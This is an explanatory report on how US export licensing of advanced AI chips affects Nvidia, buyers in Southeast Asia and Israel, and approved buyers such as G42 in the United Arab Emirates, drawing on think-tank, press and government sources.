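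The other weakness is that a server refused to Johor can go to Texas only if a data centre there has the power to run it. CNAS itself argues for generous exports to allies on the grounds that, without their data centres, a lack of powered sites could again become the main limit on growth, as it was in 2024 and 2025. To get around this problem, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at a campus in Ohio that will house its chips for OpenAI. A foreign buyer with its own electricity and financing is therefore worth more to Nvidia than its place in the queue suggests.

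### Money for research

Chip companies pay for research largely out of sales, so a country that restricts its own sellers may eventually lose its technical lead. This argument is currently weak for Nvidia. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development, 64% more than a year earlier, and $25.7 billion on share buybacks and dividends. Research fell from 9.2% to 7.4% of revenue because revenue grew even faster.

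If export controls had taken away the full 10% of revenue in the UBS estimate and Nvidia had cut research in proportion, it would have spent about $6.3 billion on research that quarter, still 48% more than the year before. Nvidia would more likely cut its buybacks than its research.

None of this covers smaller firms. A young chip designer with a few foreign customers could well have to lay off engineers if one order stalled for six months. Such firms are the most likely to be missing from the debate because they publish no quarterly accounts. The argument about research would also be stronger for Nvidia in a slump, when companies look for things to cut.

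### Could buyers turn to Huawei?

In practice, buyers who give up on an American licence have to turn to Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend range, because AMD's and Google's chips fall under the same American rules as Nvidia's.

Huawei makes few advanced AI chips. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). It put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, roughly 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million or so estimated for the United States. Feith supports strict controls, and the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is, but Huawei's production would still be far below that of the United States even if the estimate were several times too low.

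*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes the May 2025 deal with the United Arab Emirates as allowing the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Huawei could not match that even if it sold the Emirates its entire 2026 output. It also has little reason to export many chips, because Chinese developers are short of them.

Its chips are also weaker. According to published specifications and product plans cited by Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. A year earlier, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips were catching up on paper, with the gap in computing power down to about three times from more than ten in 2018. They still expected China to remain behind because of its factories. Fewer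 than half of the chips made by SMIC, which produces most of Huawei's chips, reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

A more serious form of the objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will later compete everywhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%, and Blablová and Rahman put it at 90% before the controls. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls, so Beijing would have sought self-reliance in chips too. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, though shutting out the strongest competitor must have made it easier for Chinese chipmakers to find customers. The fall in Nvidia's share reflects the controls on China and Beijing's pressure to buy local, so it is not evidence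 that requiring licenses for exports to Malaysia makes Malaysians buy from Huawei.

### Software habits

Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software platform developers use to write and tune programs for its chips. Code written for CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers found CANN unstable and badly documented, and that Huawei sent teams of engineers to help large customers move their code. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

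Sellers worry that customers who make the effort to switch will not come back. Nvidia similarly warns investors in a filing that demand could fall if popular open models run mainly on competitors' platforms. Evidence from China partly supports this worry. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for running finished models, which needs less specialised software, and to save their Nvidia chips for training. Customers can therefore leave in stages, starting with the work that is easiest to move.

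Third-country licensing has not forced buyers to abandon American software. A developer in Kuala Lumpur who cannot get servers delivered can still rent Nvidia chips in another country and keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. CNAS doubts that chip sales alone create lasting loyalty, and notes that Beijing is spending billions on domestic chips. Licensing threatens American software abroad mainly where licences are so slow or so often refused that a whole country's developers learn something else. The present rules are far from causing this in countries with a presumption of approval, but the risk is greater under case-by-case review, as in Malaysia.

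### A reputation for unreliable supply

A buyer planning a data centre wants to know that it can get replacement chips in five years. Egan, also of CNAS, argued in July 2025 that relying heavily on restrictions risked alienating allies and encouraging rival supply chains, and that even close partners had begun to call for computing power that did not depend on the United States. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule were never enforced, but they showed other governments that Washington was able and willing to ration the chips.

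It is plausible that resentment of licensing costs American chip companies foreign sales, but this is nearly impossible to measure. Sales figures show no damage. Revenue from Nvidia's customers other than the largest cloud companies, a group that includes foreign governments, rose 195% in the year to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But buyers have few alternatives during a shortage, so resentment would affect sales only once they could choose other suppliers.

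Part of the problem is that the rules kept changing. In under two years, Malaysian companies went from a planned national cap to no licence requirement, and then to case-by-case review. A steady licence requirement might have annoyed them less.

Companies can add to their losses by being more cautious than the rules require. In November 2026 Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that this might lead the company to restrict itself and gradually lose its edge (*Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). Zhang has no inside knowledge of Nvidia and the newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but his prediction fits the New York Fed's finding that suppliers also drop lawful customers.

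### Promoting exports while licensing them

The American government both licenses AI chip exports and promotes them. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to help American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said the United States has a duty to promote its technology as well as protect it.

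CNAS supports the programme and compares the alternative to 5G mobile networks, where American companies pioneered much of the technology but Huawei built the networks around the world. Washington then spent years and billions of dollars trying to undo the result. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to export but has few AI chips. Something similar could happen with AI once Huawei has more chips.

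The chip shortage also affects the programme, because its packages need chips that American cloud companies want too. Aktiencheck.de cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government plans to name more than two dozen "national AI champions", including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and give them quicker export licences and official support abroad. That would reduce delays for the largest sellers but leave smaller competitors in the ordinary queue.

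### When the shortage ends

The strength of the sellers' case depends on how long chips stay scarce, and industry executives disagree about that. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main makers of memory chips, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. New factories take two to four years to build, and chipmakers are cautious about building them because previous booms left them with capacity they could not sell.

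Expecting demand to stay high, Nvidia raised its commitments to buy components and factory capacity from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. Of that, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. If demand weakened before then, Nvidia would own parts that it had no orders for, much as it did with the H20 but on a far larger scale. Losing a $100 million order would then cost Nvidia closer to $100 million than to $75 million, because it would already have paid for the components.

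Losing customers would matter most if Huawei had chips to spare by the time American supply caught up with demand. On the 2026 estimates, Huawei would first have to multiply its output many times, while also supplying Chinese buyers who want every chip it makes. If the shortage ended in 2027, a buyer that was refused a licence would probably still have no other supplier. By 2030 that could have changed, and a government that had moved its developers to Huawei's Ascend chips in the meantime would have less reason to return to American ones.

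## What does licensing cost the countries that buy the chips?

During a chip shortage, a slow licence costs Nvidia almost nothing, because another customer takes the chips. A buyer that loses its place in the queue is much worse off, because it has often already paid for land, a building and a power connection that earn nothing until the servers arrive.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the Malaysian owner of the Johor data centre has ordered $100 million of servers. It has borrowed $30 million for the building at 8% a year, and it expects the servers to bring in $2.5 million a month after running costs. A six-month wait then adds $1.2 million in interest and delays $15 million of income. The owner may earn most of that income later if its customer waits, but none of it if the customer signs with another data centre. Any operator that builds before its chips arrive runs the same risk.

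### Lenders and delivery dates

Licensing may delay financing even before a decision is made. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told the broadcaster CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says some Malaysian deals were on hold even before the November 2026 rule came out.

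*New AI Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, warns lenders that licensing can affect the value of collateral, as well as delivery dates and customer revenue. Servers are often the most valuable thing a bank can seize if the borrower defaults. But a transfer within Malaysia now needs a licence too, so a bank that repossessed the Johor servers might need BIS's permission to sell them to another Malaysian company. A cautious bank will lend less against them or charge more.

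An operator that has not started building can choose a country to which sellers can ship without a licence, such as Japan or Germany. This would remove one source of delay, but it would not help an operator whose main customers are Chinese, because the remote-access control applies worldwide. The five-country list could also grow. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, calls the list an initial step and says Washington might look at other markets later.

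A licence can also reassure a lender, because it means the US government has examined the buyer and approved the sale. This reassurance has mattered more since American and Singaporean authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the new rules would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. But an honest operator can't offer lenders this reassurance until it has the licence.

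### How long does BIS take?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 puts the average time well under that limit, even though a government shutdown closed offices for 43 days. But that average covers all controlled goods, including firearms and fracking equipment, not just chips.

Figures on waiting times for chip licences are less reliable. The Semiconductor Industry Association collected them from its members for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A person familiar with BIS replied that such exports need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist, which suggests that many of them were difficult cases.

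Evidence for 2026 comes from surveys of exporters. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology exporters. More than half said their average review took over 180 days, and a third reported over 300. CSIS acknowledges that trade associations distributed the survey, that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer, and that it could not check the replies.

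| Exports | Period | Waiting time in days | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controlled goods | Fiscal year 2023 | 38 (average) | CSIS |
| All controlled goods | 2024 | 60 (average) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| All controlled goods | 2025 | 62 (average) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Chips to allies | First half of 2025 | 76 (average) | TTNews |
| Technology firms for which China is not a main market (7 firms) | Early 2026 | 135 (median) | CSIS |
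| Technology firms for which China is a main market (20 firms) | Early 2026 | 210 (median) | CSIS |

For a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand, the 135-day figure is probably the closest guide to the wait, though it comes from only seven firms. The longest waits appear to involve China. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, according to *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) from the US-China Business Council, whose members trade with China.

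The official average and the surveys may both be right, because BIS's figure covers only the applications it processed, about 30,500 in 2025, and not those still waiting. If an office approved easy cases quickly and set hard ones aside, it would report a respectable average while some buyers waited for years. Applications for the five countries added in November 2026 get case-by-case review, so many of them are likely to be hard cases.

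BIS also has fewer people to read licence applications. Its headcount fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, and at least 15 licensing officers left, according to TTNews. The article also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR story, one current and two former employees said he personally screened all applications for fear of a wrong decision. A letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in July said approvals had slowed to a trickle.

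The person who defended BIS to Bloomberg denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and blamed the lower output partly on the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. BIS got a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement staff, who don't process licences. The November rule therefore sends more difficult applications to an office that was already slow. The first of them will reach the 90-day limit in February 2027.

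### Objections to the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer's access would have depended heavily on how much Washington trusted its government. On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about its limits on some EU member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

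Ten EU members were in the top tier, and the other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were not. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but the rule would have counted a German company's sale of servers to a Portuguese company against Portugal's cap.

Switzerland, India and Israel were also in the middle tier, each with the same three-year cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of the size of its economy. Vetted companies could have avoided the cap, but India's limit still looks odd beside the deal that the Trump administration made with the United Arab Emirates four months later. Under that deal, the Emirates could import 500,000 chips a year, about thirty times the yearly average that India's cap would have permitted.

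Malaysia's government was calmer, at least in public, though it was courting investors and had good reason to sound relaxed. A deputy minister told parliament that the country would probably be in the middle tier and that AI data centres might face challenges, but that the wider data centre business would continue, as reported in The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025). The trade ministry suggested that the restrictions could encourage local innovation, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology*.

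The tiers had one advantage for buyers, because BIS published the limits. A small Malaysian company could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Since November 2026 it has generally needed a licence for its first server, and it cannot look up how many it may have.

By contrast, the change eased restrictions on American cloud companies in Malaysia, because it removed the rule's 7% limit per country. TechNode Global reported that analysts at the Malaysian bank MIDF expected this to leave room for more capacity in Malaysia.

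### Local operators and their American rivals

An American-owned data centre in Thailand can get its servers without waiting for a licence, but a Thai company ordering the same servers for a data centre there has to wait for BIS to approve one.

A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to gain from the rules. Their customers can count on getting new chips, while local operators take longer to buy them and have to spend more on customer checks and on staff who understand American regulations. If local operators also turn away doubtful customers, some of their servers will sit unused.

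Most Thai and Malaysian companies that only want to use AI should notice little, because they can still rent computing power from an American cloud company. Hendrichs says licensing hurts those that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want AI systems under their own control. He thinks it will hurt the two countries' ambitions to host computing, Malaysia's most of all because it has built the most.

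American ownership of much of the industry also limits the damage. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the rule, saying the country's largest cloud operators are mostly Western and use their capacity mainly for themselves. This is reassuring about jobs and construction, but less so for Malaysian firms that hoped to compete with those operators.

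Depending on American companies is also risky. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has recently talked about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, although it is unclear what he will do. If he did restrict them, the five countries would lose some of the access that the exemption now protects.

### Chinese customers and existing contracts

Many of South-east Asia's data centres were planned around Chinese demand. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) cites a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project. The source said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in the region might never be built. That estimate is one anonymous person's guess and is best read as a pessimistic upper limit.

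Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to restricted users have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. If BIS took 62 days to decide, its average in 2025, an operator would have to apply by 17 December 2026. If it took 135 days, the operator would have had to apply by 5 October, six weeks before BIS announced the rule.

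Before an operator can apply for a license, it has to know who its customers are. The control also covers some customers who work for Chinese companies, such as a Singaporean firm that trains AI models for one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to amend their offtake contracts, in which customers commit in advance to buying capacity, so that they can ask about their customers' customers.

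Some operators may not be able to ask. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, says that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he adds that colocation operators, which provide the building and power while customers install their own equipment, may know little about who uses it. An honest operator could therefore fail a supplier's checks.

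Malaysia plans to require data centres by law to disclose how many controlled chips they import. A legal duty would give operators a stronger reason to press clients for information, and records they could use to answer general suspicion. Johari has said that Malaysia has not yet received evidence that data centre tenants re-exported chips in breach of American rules. But his ministry had not yet collected details of operators' Chinese customers, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

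### What has happened to investment?

In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), or 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Mustaffa reports that the country's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but CNA describes the 117 as approved projects, so many may not be running yet.

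Thailand also drew US$9 billion of data centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025, and Malaysia drew US$4 billion, which put both among the world's top recipients, according to UN figures that CNA cites. These totals are not comparable with Malaysia's own figures, which count approved projects that can still shrink or fail.

All these figures predate the November rule, so they show what is at stake, not what licensing has cost. The first signs since then are mixed. Shares in two Malaysian data centre builders fell nearly 20% the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. An analyst cited in the article said an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. If the analyst meant the AI Diffusion Rule, uncertainty alone caused the delay, because BIS never enforced that rule.

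Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expects projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the American rules to have trouble getting funding.

The effect on Malaysia's economy as a whole looks small. The bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, which assumes six months of disruption at existing data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. By comparison, the economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. One likely reason for the small effect is that much of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on imported servers, which add nothing to the host country's output until they start generating revenue.

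Stricter rules could even help in the long run. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, called them a "good wake-up call" that could make the region more attractive to investors if governments improve their controls. That seems plausible for Singapore, which markets itself as reliable, but the benefit is less clear for a Johor developer whose main tenant is Chinese.

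### Chip designers in Israel

The November rule also affects companies that design chips. Most own no factories, so an Israeli start-up, for example, would typically send its design to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes and ships the chip. BIS presumes that certain chips made with the most advanced processes belong to the top controlled class. Since November, the manufacturer has needed a licence to ship such chips to any destination unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized".

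Authorized status is open only to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5. Israel is in neither group, and Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. A start-up with one chip may have nothing else to sell while it waits for approval, unlike a large company with other products.

The Israeli offices of an American chip company should be better placed because the company is headquartered in the United States. But some provisions depend on the designer's location as well as its parent company, and the National Law Review advises factories to check both.

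BIS wants to stop restricted users from having chips made under another company's name, and individual approval is a reasonable way to find out who is behind a design. Approval also exempts a designer's chips from this particular licence requirement. But an Israeli company with no Chinese links must prove that to BIS, while a similar company in Taiwan can qualify by a quicker route.

### What can a buying country do?

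Malaysia has tightened its own export controls by requiring a permit to export advanced AI chips, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). When the permits were introduced, analysts quoted in Focus Malaysia's *MITI tightens controls amid US pressure over AI chip flow* saw little risk of a US restriction on Malaysia, but BIS later imposed a licence requirement. The same requirement applies to Thailand, which has not fully implemented its export control system, and Indonesia, which has no dedicated one. Malaysia's controls may still help individual buyers, because BIS considers a country's controls when it reviews a licence application.

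Brazil might gain more from a different reform. Fedasiuk calls Brazil the outlier on the list and points out that its looser rules on disclosing who runs companies make buyers harder to check.

Bilateral deals have achieved more, at least in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates won licence-free sales to approved companies. Saudi Arabia also signed an agreement, though sellers still need licences to ship there. BIS presents both agreements as a way for allies to invest in American chips under strong security conditions. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that Washington would have been less willing to agree to such large sales without control over who received the chips.

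Other countries will find it hard to copy the Emirates because the Emirates offered vast amounts of money and electricity. Egan recommended tailored partnerships with Brazil and India in July 2025, but sixteen months later BIS put Brazil on its list of diversion risks. Singapore has begun talks with Washington about trusted access for its companies, and Malaysia is discussing the new rule, but neither has announced an exemption.

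The remaining option is to buy advanced chips from China, but Huawei has few to spare. Using them is also legally risky. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using advanced Chinese chips could be breaking American law, because the chips were probably made with American technology and without the necessary permission. The Thai source expects Chinese cloud companies in Thailand to turn to Chinese chips if they cannot get American ones. Local operators would risk more by doing so, because they could lose their future supply from Nvidia. Malaysia tests and packages AI chips but does not make them, so it has no domestic supplier.

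## What changed when approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates no longer needed licences?

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of Washington relaxing its chip licensing for a third country. BIS began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips there in November 2023, because it then listed the country in group D:4 over missile technology concerns. In July 2026 it dropped the requirement for Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American ones, but kept it for everyone else.

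The main Emirati beneficiary is G42, an AI and data centre company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The second company on the list, Core42, is G42's cloud division.

### Buying chips under licence, 2023 to 2026

When the licence requirement began, American lawmakers were already questioning G42's dealings with China. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms that same month, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), and promised to divest from Huawei. In 2024 it obtained licences for Nvidia chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that year, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 had other reasons to choose American partners, but the possibility that it might be refused a licence probably helped persuade it.

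In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. G42 was to receive 100,000 of the reported 500,000 chips a year, or 20%, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026). Many of the chips were to go to a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI.

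The chips did not follow quickly. That autumn BIS approved exports for American companies' projects in the Emirates, including Microsoft's and Oracle's, but not yet sales to G42. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, the top of its Blackwell range. That was about a third of G42's reported yearly share, and enough to fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the size of Stargate UAE. The department approved the same amount for Humain, a Saudi AI company.

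NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the people who described the deal would not say what these were. G42 says it physically locks down its data centres, buys no Chinese hardware for them, and keeps the computing network separate from cameras and cooling systems, which an intruder might find easier to break into. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department approved this system, which G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment.

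According to the Emirati ambassador in Washington, the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the deal. Licensing clearly explains only the first six months of that wait. Nvidia's order queue, unfinished buildings and the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, could each have contributed to the rest. Officials did not spend all of the first six months on security, either. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges. A government can use a licence requirement to bargain over other matters, which delays the buyer for reasons that have little to do with diversion.

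### The July rule, step by step

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 to A:5, the group for close partners. This made more licence exceptions available for many kinds of goods, including satellites and drone equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that each exception has its own conditions, contrary to some press reports that described all of these goods as licence-free.

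The change of group did not remove the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS kept it for the Emirates by name. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. That requirement was still in the regulations, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains, and BIS chose to keep enforcing it in the Emirates but not in most other countries.

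BIS then exempted a list of recipients. The table shows which rules now apply to each kind of buyer. The wider exception in the third column, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers other sensitive goods, such as some military items and thermal imaging cameras for guarding data centres.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Licence needed for AI chips? | Eligible for the wider exception? | Does approval expire? |
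|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Yes | No date set |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other buyers | Yes, with a presumption of approval | No | Not applicable |

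Since every end user must be on the list, a ministry can buy servers without a licence but a state-owned oil company cannot. Moving the ministry's servers to an unlisted company later would also need a licence, even within the UAE.

Other companies can ask to join. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. This timetable is about half as long as the 62 days BIS took on average to decide a single licence application in 2025, and one approval covers every later shipment. The procedure does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which normally help BIS with export controls.

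The bans, customs filings and record-keeping that apply to every sale remain. Covington adds that a seller still needs a licence if it knows the chips will be used to train AI models for Chinese companies for military-intelligence purposes.

### Becoming "U.S. companies" by April 2027

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on the list. BIS does not define the phrase, and export control lawyers had never seen such a condition, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). It might only require registering in an American state, which would take a few days and change little, or it might require selling a majority of the shares to Americans or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised majority American ownership, and G42 has held exploratory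 talks about such a sale. In its public statement, G42 said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with the rules.

A majority sale of G42 would give the US government more control over the company than most licences do, but it could also ruin part of its business. G42 sells what it calls sovereign AI, which lets governments in the Middle East and Africa run AI systems on its computers without giving up legal control of their data. American companies must hand over data to American investigators who have a warrant, wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

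The wording also leaves it unclear when the two companies would lose their approval. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that they must reapply if they fail to become American. But under a note beside the list in the Federal Register, their approval ends automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading, G42 could become American and still lose its approval because BIS had not issued a notice. If G42 has to reapply and officials use the full 35 days, it needs to file by 2 March 2027 to have an answer in time.

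The deadline gives Washington back some of the leverage it lost when it stopped licensing each sale. Officials can review G42's conduct before renewing the approval, or make renewal conditional on more investment, as they did with the licences in 2025. G42's lenders may not see an approval with nine months left as much more secure than a licence, which generally lasts four years.

### What the $950 saving measures

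BIS estimated that the rule would save 25 hours and $950 a year. It multiplied about 50 avoided licence applications by 29.7 minutes each and valued the time at $38 an hour. Estimates like this, which agencies make under the Paperwork Reduction Act, cover roughly the time people spend filling in government forms.

The figure is incomplete even as a measure of paperwork. BIS expects companies to use licence exceptions more often and estimates that each submission for one takes 1.5 hours on average, but it did not say how many submissions there would be. If each of the 50 applications became one such submission, exporters would spend 75 hours to save 25 hours on applications. BIS also attributes the fall in applications to the wider licence exceptions, which cover other goods. Approved buyers get AI chips under a separate exemption, so the estimate may not include any applications for chips.

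The saving that BIS reported does not include the value of faster access, which BIS did not try to estimate. It classed the rule as "not significant" and issued it without public comment. In the Johor example, which uses invented figures and a far smaller order than G42's, a six-month wait on $100 million of servers cost the owner $1.2 million in interest, more than 1,200 times the yearly saving that BIS reported for a whole country.

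But faster access to chips is valuable only if the data centre is ready for them, and removing licences does not prevent war damage or the resulting delays and costs. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. In the article's model, a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months to connect in the Emirates before the war and two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, 10% higher costs for everything except the computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year, returns in the Emirates fell below those in the United States.

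### The reasons offered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave defence ties as its first reason for the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The United States named the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the Emirates supported the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. BIS added in the Federal Register that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also pointed to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to the sales that American technology firms could expect.

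These are reasons to do the Emirates a favour, but they do not bear on whether chips sent there will stay there. On that question, BIS argued that the Emirates is a regional leader in export controls and that a US export control officer stationed there works with the local authorities. BIS also acknowledged that smuggling networks could exploit the country's new status and its excellent transport links. The officer is useful, particularly with so few approved buyers to watch, but a licence could have required those buyers to admit the officer and report each delivery.

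As long as chips are scarce, those that go to the Emirates are not available in the United States. The Emirates have promised to match their AI construction at home with investment in American data centres, and BIS says the arrangement will not compromise the American build-out.

### The objections

Just Security's main security objection is that Washington gave up oversight it had only just put in place. G42 can now buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, without the conditions attached to the November 2025 approval. BIS can no longer refuse a particular order because it looks too large or because intelligence has turned up a worrying customer. Just Security also argues that the American government will have less power to protect advanced model weights stored in the Gulf from theft.

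BIS still has some control. It can refuse licences to all unlisted Emirati buyers, and it can let G42's approval lapse in April 2027. The eight American companies have headquarters and executives within reach of American courts. The objection is therefore much stronger for G42 than for Microsoft. It is also stronger before April 2027 than after, provided that officials use the deadline to closely examine what G42 has done.

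Critics also cite the Emirates' links to China. American intelligence agencies have warned about the country's relationship with Beijing, and Just Security mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei. G42 replies that it broke with Chinese firms in 2023 and built its data centres from Western equipment. Most of the public evidence for this comes from G42, but Microsoft has had a seat on its board since 2024 and would have a lot to lose if the claims were false. G42's reply doesn't cover other Emirati companies, which have made no such promises, although sales to them still need a BIS licence.

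Just Security raises the remaining objection, that financial ties may have helped to bring about the July rule. It reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, before the Commerce Department approved G42's chips. It offers no direct evidence that these ties influenced the rule, and the timing alone proves little. G42 still got its approval about six weeks later than the American companies, and for far fewer chips than it had sought. Officials could also have had ordinary strategic reasons for rewarding a wartime ally.

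Case-by-case licensing would not have removed the conflict of interest, because the same administration would have decided on the licences. But it would have left a record of the quantity, stated use and written conditions of each sale for a later Congress to examine, whereas the approved list leaves only one decision to examine.

### Compliance since July 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly accused an approved Emirati buyer of diverting chips, and BIS seems to have published nothing about how well the buyers are complying. The most prominent recent allegation of diversion concerns Megaspeed in Singapore, where sellers could then ship chips without a licence. Megaspeed has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to a letter from members of Congress that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in November.

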